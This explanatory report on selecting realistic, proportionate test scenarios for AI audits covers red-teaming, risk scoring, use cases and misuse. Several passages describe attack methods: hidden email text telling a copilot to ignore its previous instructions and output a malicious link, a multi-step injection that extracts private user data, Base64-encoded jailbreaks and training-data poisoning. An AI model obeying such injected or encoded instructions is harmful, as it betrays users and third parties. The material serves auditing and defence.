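# Choosing realistic and proportionate test scenarios for AI audits

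## What a test scenario is and why auditors must choose

AI auditing means examining artificial-intelligence systems to establish whether they behave safely and do what their makers claim. Auditors read documents, interview staff and try the system out, and to try it out they need scenarios. A scenario is a concrete test situation with a system, an actor who has a purpose, a course of events and a possible harm. "A fraudster asks a bank's chatbot for another customer's balance" is a scenario, while "privacy" is only a topic. Nobody can try every scenario, because people can say almost anything to a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply), and the same words can get a different reply the next time. Auditors therefore have to choose, and their choice largely determines what the test can find.

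Red teaming, in which testers play the adversary, is much older than AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the opposing side. The US National Security Agency used "red teams" to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later a hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

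### Red-teaming, benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, as an attacker might, or as a user might by accident. Testers adapt as they go. For example, if a request framed as a story gets a harmful answer, they try more stories. A success shows that the system can fail in that way and, if the testers can reproduce it, how the failure happens. Red-teaming doesn't measure how often the failure will occur among real users.

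The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test on a fixed set of tasks. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a trial safety benchmark released by the industry group ML Commons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and a program to score the answers. Because every model receives the same prompts, auditors can use a benchmark to compare models, but it covers only harms that somebody has already identified.

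Penetration testing comes from computer security. The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, often by combining several weaknesses. A finding states that an attacker can get in, by what route and with what consequences. Penetration testing closely resembles red-teaming. According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once the tester has shown a feasible path for the attacker's influence and tied the resulting behaviour to a violation of the system's purpose. Coaxing an email assistant into writing a rude sentence would not qualify, but showing that a stranger's message can make it send out the customer list would.

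An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, with recorded evidence and a conclusion others can rely on. It can draw on all three kinds of test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit: verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The paper covers developers of the most capable models, but its distinctions also apply to a modest office product. So does its warning that a conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks as the software changes. For that reason, it calls for each finding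 to state the assumptions it rests on.

How much a clean result proves depends partly on the number of prompts and the failure rate being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a system produces harmful output at some rate *p* with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. A run of *n* prompts without a harmful reply multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^*n*. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, this factor is about 0.07 if *p* is 1 per cent, so the clean run is strong evidence for the lower rate. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the factor is 0.77 and the odds change little. One harmful reply among the 520 would change them more, multiplying the odds of the worse hypothesis by 1.54. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, which near-identical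 prompts are not. If the assumption holds, a clean benchmark result can provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. A reproduced failure shows that the system can produce the harmful output, but no feasible number of clean runs can show that a rare harm is impossible.

### Models and systems

A model is the program that turns an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues use "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window, a filter, a store of documents or a connection to email. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) calls the application a product and uses "system" for the product together with its monitoring, engineers and users. The narrower sense of "system" is enough to describe a test.

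Users interact with a model through a system, and one model can be part of many systems. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool for aspiring novelists may need to write about crime, while a mathematics tutor for children does not, so the same paragraph can pass in one product and fail in the other. A system's tools matter more than its audience. An image may be harmless to generate and save, and an email function has many innocent uses, but emailing that image to the wrong person does damage that testing either component alone would not reveal.

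Some failures don't involve the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, describes an AI application for processing video that contained an outdated version of a common video library. An attacker could upload a specially crafted file to reach the service's internal resources. Testing the model with thousands of prompts would not have revealed this flaw. The fix was to update the library and cut it off from the network.

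### The parts of a scenario

Microsoft's team describes each of its tests with the same five parts, and the scheme works well for planning tests too. The system is whatever the team is testing, end to end. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The third part is tactics, techniques and procedures, which are terms from computer security that describe the attack in increasing detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gaining access to the model; a technique is a method, such as a hidden instruction; and a procedure is the exact series of steps that another tester could repeat. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

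Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a copilot (an assistant inside other software) that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden text that tells the copilot to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The scammer is the actor. The technique is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software if the user clicks it. Changing any one part changes the test. For instance, if the copilot stripped links from its summaries, this scammer would need another way to profit.

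The actor in a scenario need not be hostile. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary people who run into a failure by accident, and it judges that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has worked to extract it. In one operation the team played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and studied how a chatbot replied over many turns. In another it asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes. Most research on attacks and defences nevertheless assumes bad intent. Ofcom also lists "ordinary use" among the common kinds of scenario, and cites the Google search feature that told people eating rocks can be healthy. In an email product, a user with two contacts called Sam might ask the assistant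 to "reply to Sam with the salary figures", and the assistant might pick the wrong one. The user's tactics and techniques amount to one ambiguous sentence, but the weakness and the impact are as real as in the scammer's case.

### Two assistants built on one model

Two versions of a hypothetical product show how much the choice of scenarios depends on the system. Both use the same language model to help office workers write.

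| | Drafting assistant | Sending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Text that the user types or pastes in | The same, and the messages in the user's inbox |
| What it can do | Return text to the user | Return text to the user, and send email in the user's name |
| Who can put words in front of the model | The user, who may paste in text by other people | The user, and anyone who sends the user an email |
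| What must happen before its words reach a third person | The user copies them out and sends them | Nothing more, unless the product asks for approval first |

Microsoft's Copilot falls between the two because it reads incoming mail but can only show text, so the scammer in that example still needs the user to click. With the assistant that can send mail, a hidden instruction might work without a click.

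### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an auditor draws up a modest plan for one product: 10 harms, 5 kinds of actor and 8 routes by which a harmful request or instruction could arrive. That gives 400 combinations, and repeating each one 20 times, because the model's replies vary, takes 8,000 runs. Even 20 repetitions are few, since a failure that occurs on average once in 20 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 clean runs to keep the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1 per cent failure rate below 5 per cent. Doing 299 runs for every combination would take 119,600 runs.

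A person or program must judge the result of each prompt, which takes more work than running the prompts. At two minutes each, 8,000 judgements take about 267 hours, and one practitioner told Ofcom that reviewers often reach saturation after 20. Microsoft's team uses language models as judges. It finds that they do well at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less well in specialised fields like medicine or cybersecurity, where it turns to human experts.

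Ofcom's paper gives illustrative figures for a social media company, with many children among its users, that red-teams a new chatbot for a single kind of harm, content about eating disorders. The exercise uses 10,000 prompts and takes 143 person-days, 43 of which are spent assembling the team, setting the scope and developing scenarios before anyone runs a prompt. Ofcom expects later exercises to take less work. But even with half the work per harm, testing for ten harms would occupy three people for most of a year.

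An auditor can rule out some of the 8,000 runs before testing. For example, the drafting assistant receives no email, so no attacker can reach it that way, and the auditor can drop that route for every harm and every actor. The auditor still has to prioritize the remaining combinations.

### Risk, and where scenarios come from

That order depends on risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Likelihood is how probable it is that the harm will occur in use. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which depends on how many people it would affect, how deeply, and whether anyone could undo it. A clumsy sentence from the drafting assistant is likely but trivial. The sending assistant may be far less likely to email a confidential file to a stranger, but that may well be the greater risk because the email could not be recalled. Proportionality means matching testing effort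 to likelihood, severity and what a test could change.

Auditors can draw candidate scenarios from four sources:

- The use case, meaning what the system does, for whom, and with what data and tools, yields the situations that ordinary users will meet.
- Plausible misuse covers what some identifiable actor has both the motive and the means to attempt with this product.
- High-impact boundaries are the points where output becomes a serious or hard-to-undo effect in the world, such as sending, paying, deleting or publishing.
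- Past incidents, recorded events in which AI systems caused or contributed to harm, supply failures that have already happened to somebody.

A scenario that turns up in several sources is usually a good candidate. For example, the salary email to the wrong Sam falls within the use case and also crosses a high-impact boundary.

### Why the choice needs a record

Two competent teams can red-team the same product and reach different findings. Bengio and colleagues report that a team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the outcome, including which risks the team finds. They cite doubts in the research about whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. They add that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources. Majumdar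 and colleagues find no consensus in the field on the scope or structure of red-teaming exercises, or on how to assess them.

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the targeted harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate counts as a measurement of safety. Kaur gives one reason for doubt, which is that the rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model. A stricter judge can therefore raise the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

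This criticism applies less to the failures a red team reports than to its claims of finding none. A failure that others can reproduce still counts, regardless of who found it or how odd their instructions were. But "we found no serious problems" means almost nothing until the reader knows who looked, where, with what access and how often. An auditor therefore has to record which scenarios the team ran, who judged the results, and which scenarios the team left out and why. For the drafting assistant, one entry might read "Instructions arriving by email: not tested, because the product reads no email." If the maker later connects the assistant to an inbox, anyone with the record can see that the reason no longer applies and the test is now needed.

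## Use case: deriving scenarios from what the system does

A use case is what a system does, for whom, and with what data and tools. It is broader than a scenario. For example, "answering staff questions about pay" is a use case, and one scenario within it is a clerk who asks about one employee and receives another's salary. An auditor can derive many scenarios from a good description of the use case, but the description has to match what people do with the system, which its maker may not know.

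### Intended, advertised and actual use

The intended purpose is the use the maker designed the system for, which the specification and instructions should describe. The advertised purpose is what the maker promises in its sales material. Actual use is what people do with the system. The maker of the drafting assistant, for example, may have designed it for routine office letters and advertised it as help with "any document", while a personnel department pastes in doctors' notes and asks for dismissal letters. An auditor working from the specification alone would test the assistant on meeting invitations, and would not check whether it invents a reason for a dismissal or puts a diagnosis in a letter that the employee's manager will read.

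Documents are enough to establish a system's intended and advertised purposes, but the auditor needs evidence from users to establish its actual use. Usage records show what people type or paste, how often they do it and which functions they call. The auditor can't tell from a record of 400 pasted contracts what users wanted from them, but can find out through interviews. A user might say that she pastes in whole email threads because the assistant can't open her inbox, so other people's words routinely reach the model. She may not mention uses her employer forbids, though these may still appear in the records.

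Support tickets, the questions and complaints that users send to the maker, show where the product surprised people. A complaint that the assistant "keeps shortening the patient's medication list" shows that a clinic is using it and gives auditors a scenario to test. But users don't file tickets about errors they never notice, so a lack of complaints about invented facts is weak evidence that the assistant doesn't invent any.

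Usage records can contain salaries, diagnoses and private quarrels, so the auditor may have to work only from counts by topic, or from examples with the names removed by the deployer's staff. Before launch there are no usage records, so the auditor can watch a small group of trial users or study how staff did the job without the product, for instance by reading a sample of the letters they wrote last month.

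A rare use may still need a lot of testing. If one request in a thousand is for a dismissal letter, a test set that mirrors the usage records will contain very few of them, even though a false statement in such a letter could deprive someone of their livelihood. The records are more useful for finding out which uses exist than for deciding how much to test each one.

### Starting from the harm

Once the auditor knows the use, the next step is to plan the scenarios. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from impact, although it comes last in Microsoft's five-part description of an attack. The team names the harms that could occur in the real world, then works backwards through the ways an adversary could cause them. They argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques.

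For the assistant that sends email, an auditor might start by supposing that a competitor has obtained a confidential price list. The assistant could have sent it to the wrong address because the user typed an ambiguous name, because it forwarded a thread with an old attachment, or because an incoming message contained a hidden instruction. Each explanation is a scenario, but only the hidden instruction needs an attacker, so an auditor who began with a catalogue of attacks would probably have missed the other two.

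An attack can take several steps to cause harm. In one of Microsoft's operations, the team first used prompt injections in languages with little training data to discover the names of the product's internal functions. It then planted instructions in material the model would read that led it to write a script calling those functions. Finally, the team ran the script and extracted private user data. A test that stopped after the first step would have shown only that the model reveals some function names.

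To anticipate harms, the team asks what the system can do and where people use it. Knowing what the system can do can rule out some attacks. Base64, for example, is a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". Larger models can often decode it, so an attacker may get them to follow a harmful instruction by encoding it. A smaller model may not be able to decode it at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and judge that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. They also suggest that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not need to be assessed for those risks.

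Greater ability can also create a weakness. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. This makes them more helpful, but may also make them more likely to obey jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

An auditor can check for a capability constraint in minutes by sending the model a harmless encoded sentence and asking what it means. The auditor needs to repeat the check whenever the maker changes the model, because the model may now be able to decode such sentences.

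Capability alone doesn't show how much a failure would matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare two uses of the same language model, helping with creative writing and summarising patient records. The medical use carries much more risk, although the model's abilities are identical. Leaving a drug allergy out of a summary could injure a patient, whereas leaving a character out of a short story would annoy the author. For the same reason, a model with modest abilities can do serious damage if people use it for high-stakes work.

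This advice rests on the team's experience, which by October 2024 included more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. That experience is broad enough to make the method credible, but it comes from one company and doesn't show how much the method improves the findings. The team reports no trial comparing testers who began with harms to testers who began with attacks. A team that starts from the harms it can imagine will also tend to miss others, and setting aside some time for unguided exploration is an easy precaution.

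### An inventory of outputs, sources and training

To work backwards from a harm, the auditor has to know how the system's components connect. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), now in version 1.10, describes how to find this out for systems built on language models. Before planning any attack, the red team obtains diagrams of the system and its network, and traces how information flows between the model and the other components. It then draws up an inventory with three headings.

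Under outputs, the team records what happens to the text the model produces. A summary or translation that a person reads may be inappropriate or unfair, or may disclose confidential information. If another program runs the text as a database query, an attacker may be able to tamper with the database. If the system executes it as a command or program code, the attacker may gain control of much more than the database.

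The team records the sources the model consults when it answers. An attacker has little chance of reaching the resources of a system that has no access to internal databases or the internet. If the model reads an internal database, someone could plant malicious content there. If it reads the internet, an attacker can alter a page or redirect the system to a fraudulent site.

The remaining heading is the model itself, mainly its training. Someone could poison the training data by planting false or harmful examples in it, and the risk is greater if the data comes from open collections. If the model keeps learning from what users type, an attacker could poison it simply by using the product.

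The team also lists plug-ins and their privileges, existing filters, the maker's standing instructions to the model, and any red-teaming results from other organisations. The three main headings lead to different tests for the two email assistants.

| Heading | Drafting assistant | Sending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The user reads the text before using it. Test for errors that a hurried reader would miss, such as a wrong date or an invented promise. | The text can leave as an email. Test for the same errors, and for wrong recipients, wrong attachments and messages that nobody requested. |
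| Sources | The model reads what the user types or pastes. Test pasted emails that contain somebody else's instructions. | The model also reads the inbox. Test instructions in messages the user has never opened, and confidential details that slip from one conversation into another. |
| Training | Ask whether the maker trains the model on users' drafts. If so, test whether one customer's text can reappear for another. | Ask the same about the inbox, which contains messages from people who never agreed to the maker's terms. |

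The entry on sources helps auditors avoid overlooking text that users paste in. The drafting assistant has no inbox, but a user may paste in a supplier's email, including any instruction hidden in it. That instruction can only distort a draft, which the user will probably read before sending, so a handful of tests may be enough. The sending assistant needs more tests, and how many depends on what its permissions allow.

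The auditor may be unable to complete the entry on training. Many products run on another company's model, and the institute warns that the training data of commercial models may be unknown, which makes it hard to check those models for leaks of personal information. The auditor should then record the question as open rather than write "no known problem", which would suggest that somebody had checked.

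### From risk scenario to attack scenario

The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes two kinds of scenario. A risk scenario describes where in the system a threat lies and what damage could follow. An attack scenario is a plan for testing that risk, specifying the environment, point of entry and combination of techniques.

The team develops risk scenarios in three steps:

1. It maps the flow of information between the model and the other components.
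2. It identifies the information that needs protecting, and decides how high a standard the system must meet on toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness (reliable behaviour when inputs are strange or faulty). A system that handles no personal information, for instance, doesn't need a high standard of privacy protection.
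3. It holds brainstorming sessions with other departments. Attack specialists name the parts of the system that worry them, data scientists and IT staff judge how feasible each attack is and how far the damage would spread, and managers and subject experts estimate the effect on the business. Sketches of typical users help the group imagine what people might type. The team then keeps the scenarios in which an attack is likely to succeed or would do great damage.

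The team turns a risk scenario into an attack scenario in three further steps. First, it determines which components it can examine from the inside, which depends on whether the company built or bought them. Second, it chooses the environment and lists the possible entry points. Third, it writes the attack, asking whether harmful input can get past the filters or into a source the model reads, whether the model then produces harmful output, and whether that output gets past any later checks.

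In one of the institute's examples, a system consults an organisation's internal database and might reveal confidential information about one member to another. The team first checks whether the database holds more confidential information than it needs. Next, a tester poses as a member and tries to get the model to disclose something about a colleague. Finally, the team checks whether the answer reaches the tester or a filter stops it. Even if the filter works, the team has learned that the model would have disclosed the information and that the filter is the only protection.

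The institute revised its guide after red-teaming a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. An annex, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), works through an example of this type, a chatbot for a company's internal data. The example sets a high standard for toxic output, misinformation and security, a medium one for privacy and robustness, and a low one for fairness and for high-risk or unintended use. The low standard for fairness would suit a chatbot that looks up expense rules. It would have to rise if managers started asking the chatbot whom to promote, so this step also depends on knowing the actual use.

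The example contains seven risk scenarios. In four, someone enters malicious prompts, plants false data in the document store, overloads the system or provokes harmful answers. In the fifth, staff use the chatbot to read documents they aren't allowed to open. In the sixth, garbled input makes the answers unstable. In the seventh, an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake, and every chatbot user can read it. This mistake requires no attacker or technical skill, and the worksheet rates both its feasibility and its impact as high. A tester who only tried prompts from a public collection would be unlikely to find it.

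To rank the scenarios, the institute suggests giving feasibility and impact three points each for high, two for medium and one for low, and adding them. A total of 5 or 6 means high risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 2 low. A single rating can determine whether a scenario is kept, as with the one about documents that staff have no right to open. Reviewers lowered its feasibility from "medium to high" to "low" because this environment did not manage access rights. Its impact stayed high, so its total on the institute's scale is 4, a medium risk. The reviewers' rule was to keep everything rated medium or above, but they rated this scenario "medium to low" overall in the worksheet and dropped it.

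The institute offers the scoring only as an example. Dropping the scenario may have been sensible, because there were no document restrictions to get round. But the scenario would need testing as soon as the company limited some documents to certain staff.

The worked example shows that a team can use the procedure to produce specific tests, but it cannot show that a simpler procedure would have missed anything important.

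### Asking the people who do the work

The results of brainstorming depend heavily on who attends and what they think to mention. To make this step more consistent, Choong, Greene and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University consulted 17 experts from the US financial sector for *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026). The experts came from some of the country's largest financial institutions and a cybersecurity non-profit. Each video call lasted about an hour and included two to four experts from the same organisation.

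Before the call, the experts received a worksheet with six parts: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the measures of performance. The part on users covers the people who operate the system, such as a loan officer, and the people its results affect, such as loan applicants. An auditor of the sending assistant would list the employee as the direct user, and everyone who receives one of its emails or is mentioned in one as an indirect user. Many of these indirect users have never heard of the product, and they would be harmed if it disclosed their salary or sent them a false instruction.

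The experts supplied six use cases: cyber defence, software developer productivity, gathering information on financial crime, filing suspicious activity reports, writing credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, expand them in three stages. It first wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario. It then added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, using a NIST list of generative-AI risks as a reference. Finally, it wrote a narrative and an objective for the red team.

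After each stage, the researchers reviewed the output by hand and adjusted their prompts before continuing. Checking early saved effort because they could reject an unrealistic title in seconds, without having to read and argue over a full scenario. The process produced 107 scenarios, or about 18 for each use case. Those for financial crime included monitoring cryptocurrency transactions and working out who really owns a company.

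Choong and colleagues also wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use. Its eight categories of questions cover topics including whether the narrative gives testers enough detail about the system, what the scenario assumes about an attacker's abilities and motives, and whose perspective might be missing. They have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts. In the published version, the questions about the quality of the red team's objective repeat two questions about the clarity of the use case, apparently by mistake.

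A more serious limitation is that the experts offered only internal use cases. The researchers suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing uses, or that the industry is cautious. The 107 scenarios therefore leave out the area that the experts seemed to consider riskier, since they stressed that their firms "can't get it wrong" with customers.

The researchers also asked for "top" use cases without defining the word, and the experts took it to mean those with the most potential for the organisation, often through productivity gains. An auditor who asked the same question would learn where a company hopes to benefit, and would be wise to ask separately which uses would do the most harm if they went wrong.

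The human checks are also limited, because a reviewer can strike out an unrealistic scenario much more easily than notice one that the language model never proposed. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that relying mainly on one list of risks may have narrowed the coverage. Their study only produced the scenarios, so it doesn't show how many real failures they would reveal.

### How often testers consider context

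Many people who build red-team tests don't start from a use case. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse data sets of adversarial prompts. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a flexible set of questions, and two of the researchers coded the transcripts by theme. They conclude that practitioners often neglect context. Participants wrote scenarios without a particular setting in mind, chose data sets for their size, availability or standing among researchers, and scored the results with general measures that were not tied to the product's purpose.

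Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search through the vast space of possible prompts, and 19 studied only single exchanges rather than conversations. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. The data sets they reused also had weaknesses. One participant found that many of AdvBench's harmful requests differ only superficially, so a model that refuses them all has been tested on less than the number of requests suggests.

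There were exceptions. One research scientist said he asks what the application is, for example whether it serves an insurance company, before choosing the data. Four participants collected exchanges between people and models. One of them began with an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, which provided evidence of actual use that no specification would have contained.

The sample limits how far the finding applies. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry. The researchers recruited people through public data sets and excluded work on security exploits and code generation. A student who builds a general-purpose data set may have no particular product to consider, so the study is better evidence about the makers of public test sets than about auditors with a client. For those auditors, it is mainly a warning about the public test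 sets they download.

Companies testing their own products seem to behave differently. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, participants tested the real application rather than the underlying model. TechNode Global reported that the organisers found risks often depend on the industry, use case, culture, language and organisation. The organisers recommended involving subject-matter experts throughout an application's life.

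The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants mostly used test sets made for the specific use case, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual situations. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in applications for outside users. Deciding what to test took real effort, and nobody had the right test data ready. As in the financial study, most of the applications (12 of 17) were internal. The pilot is useful evidence of what these organisations and their testers chose to do, but not of how effective their tests were.

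The foundation's summary reports no comparison between generic and tailored test sets on the same product, and neither do Choong and colleagues or Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. A fair comparison would give two teams the same product and number of hours, with one team working from public test sets and the other from the use case. Judges who didn't know which team had found each failure would then rate how serious it would be in use.

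Without such a trial, the case for tailored scenarios rests on reasoning. A public test set cannot contain the two Sams in a user's contacts, or reveal that a personnel department pastes in doctors' notes. But besides allowing comparison, public sets were written by people who didn't share the maker's assumptions about how customers behave, and the sets take little work to run. For the drafting assistant, an auditor could leave a public set of harmful requests running overnight and spend the next day on scenarios about dismissal letters.

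## Plausible misuse: who would try what, and with what help

Misuse is use outside a product's purpose. A personnel officer who pastes a doctor's note into the drafting assistant may be careless, but she isn't misusing it, because she is doing her job. Auditors can imagine far more misuse than anyone will attempt. To judge whether a case is plausible, they can ask who would attempt it, what their motive would be, what means they would have (skill, time, money and access to the product), and what the product would add.

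Suppose an employee wants to know what a colleague earns, finds the colleague's laptop unlocked, and asks the sending assistant to list every message about pay. The motive is common, and the employee needs only a few minutes alone with the laptop. The assistant makes the search fast enough to finish before the colleague returns, whereas searching years of email by hand would take too long. The scenario "criminals could use the assistant to write threats" includes an actor and suggests a motive, but the assistant adds little, since anyone who can type a request to it can type a threat. A misuse scenario is plausible only if there are credible answers to who would try it, why, by what means, and with what help from the assistant.

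### What the product adds

A product's marginal contribution is what it adds to an actor's chance of doing harm, beyond what other available means already give:

marginal contribution = P(harm with the product) − P(harm without the product)

An assistant's marginal contribution is the actor's success rate with it minus the rate without it. In both cases, the actor can still use every other available tool, such as a search engine, a library or another chatbot. Suppose a fraudster uses a free chatbot to write fake invoices and sends them to 100 companies, and 3 pay. If he switches to the drafting assistant and 3 still pay, its marginal contribution is zero, even though it wrote every invoice. If he can trick a supplier's sending assistant into emailing the invoices from the supplier's real account, and 20 pay, the contribution is 17 percentage points.

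The result depends on which alternatives the auditor assumes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of whether the model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The company measures that help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline makes sense for a developer because, if it compared each model only with the previous one, each increase might look small even as the total help grew.

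The auditor of an office product asks a narrower question, whether the product gives an actor something he can't get elsewhere today, so the right comparison is with today's alternatives. But every maker can then point to the others and conclude that its own product adds nothing. Somebody therefore has to test the shared model against a fixed baseline, and one such test covers all the products built on it.

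### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a related but different term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales material and statements determine the intended purpose. A provider that advertises help with "any document" may therefore have made dismissal letters part of the intended purpose, and could not easily call them misuse.

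The definition matters most for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires their providers to evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, consider data gathered after launch, and adopt measures against the risks they find. These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An ordinary writing assistant is probably not high-risk, although using it in decisions about hiring or dismissal could make it so. Auditors can use the definition whether or not the assistant is high-risk.

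Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists it among the core concepts that the Act either does not define or defines in a way that leaves many questions open. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 9 as also requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, for example by a malicious actor. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the principles of precaution and proportionality shape what the Act demands of providers, including the duty to anticipate misuse.

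Foreseeable misuse is broader than plausible misuse in that it doesn't require a motive. A user who treats a draft contract as legal advice means no harm, but the mistake is easy to foresee.

Foreseeability also leaves out whether the product gives people help they couldn't get elsewhere. Somebody will foreseeably ask a writing assistant how to build a bomb, out of curiosity or to see what happens, but the reply may not tell that person anything new. Article 9 comes closer to addressing this when it limits its duties to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. If an actor could get identical help elsewhere, changing the product would not reduce the danger.

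### Actor profiles

Threat modelling is an established method in computer security for working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they would go about it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of security red-teaming and should adopt its practice of imitating particular adversaries. A security team describes each adversary's goals, resources and usual tactics, techniques and procedures, and then behaves as that adversary would. The team can then concentrate on the weaknesses that the adversary would be most likely to exploit and waste less time on others.

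Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down the threat model in as much detail as possible and keeping to it during the test. Teams should base attacker profiles on threat intelligence (reports about real attackers) and the system's activity records, and update them often. They should then choose targets by weighing the potential damage and the likelihood of exploitation. Speculative profiles can still be useful, especially in research into new kinds of attack, if the team grounds them in reality.

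The paper repeats the criticism that jailbreak researchers often count the forbidden answers they extract without asking whether a web search would have supplied the same content or what anyone could do with it. A tester might report that 60 per cent of attempts succeeded even though every answer obtained was already in an encyclopedia.

Sinha and colleagues draw their evidence from a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the AI papers described preparing for the engagement, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities as separate stages, and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. The review covers what researchers write about, which may differ from what working teams do. The paper also reports no trial in which teams with profiles found more serious failures than teams without them.

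Sinha and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They answer that attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether it runs through the AI. That answer is convincing for the sending assistant, where a thief might use either a hidden instruction or a stolen password. It is less convincing for harms without an attacker, such as the invented reason in a dismissal letter.

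Even short profiles can separate the two assistants:

| Actor and motive | Means | What the drafting assistant adds | What the sending assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster who wants money | Other chatbots and a list of email addresses | Almost nothing | A trusted sender's name, if a hidden instruction works |
| Employee who wants to hide a mistake | A normal account and knowledge of the company | Convincing letters, written quickly | The same, plus old messages to imitate |
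| Nosy colleague at an unlocked laptop | A few minutes alone | Little, unless the product keeps old drafts | A fast search of the inbox, and email in the owner's name |
| Someone planning to attack a nuclear plant | The web and other chatbots | Nothing identifiable | Nothing identifiable, unless the inbox belongs to someone at the plant |

The same reasoning applies to ordinary crime as to catastrophes. An outside fraudster has no reason to prefer the drafting assistant to a free chatbot, so the auditor can also spend little time testing for fake invoices. An employee with something to hide deserves more attention, because he already has an account and knows which lies his manager would believe.

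### What attackers do in practice

Auditors who invent attacker profiles tend to make the attackers too clever. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares academic attacks on machine learning with real-world attacks. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer, and researchers use gradients to search for changes that fool the model. Computing one normally requires access to the model's internals.

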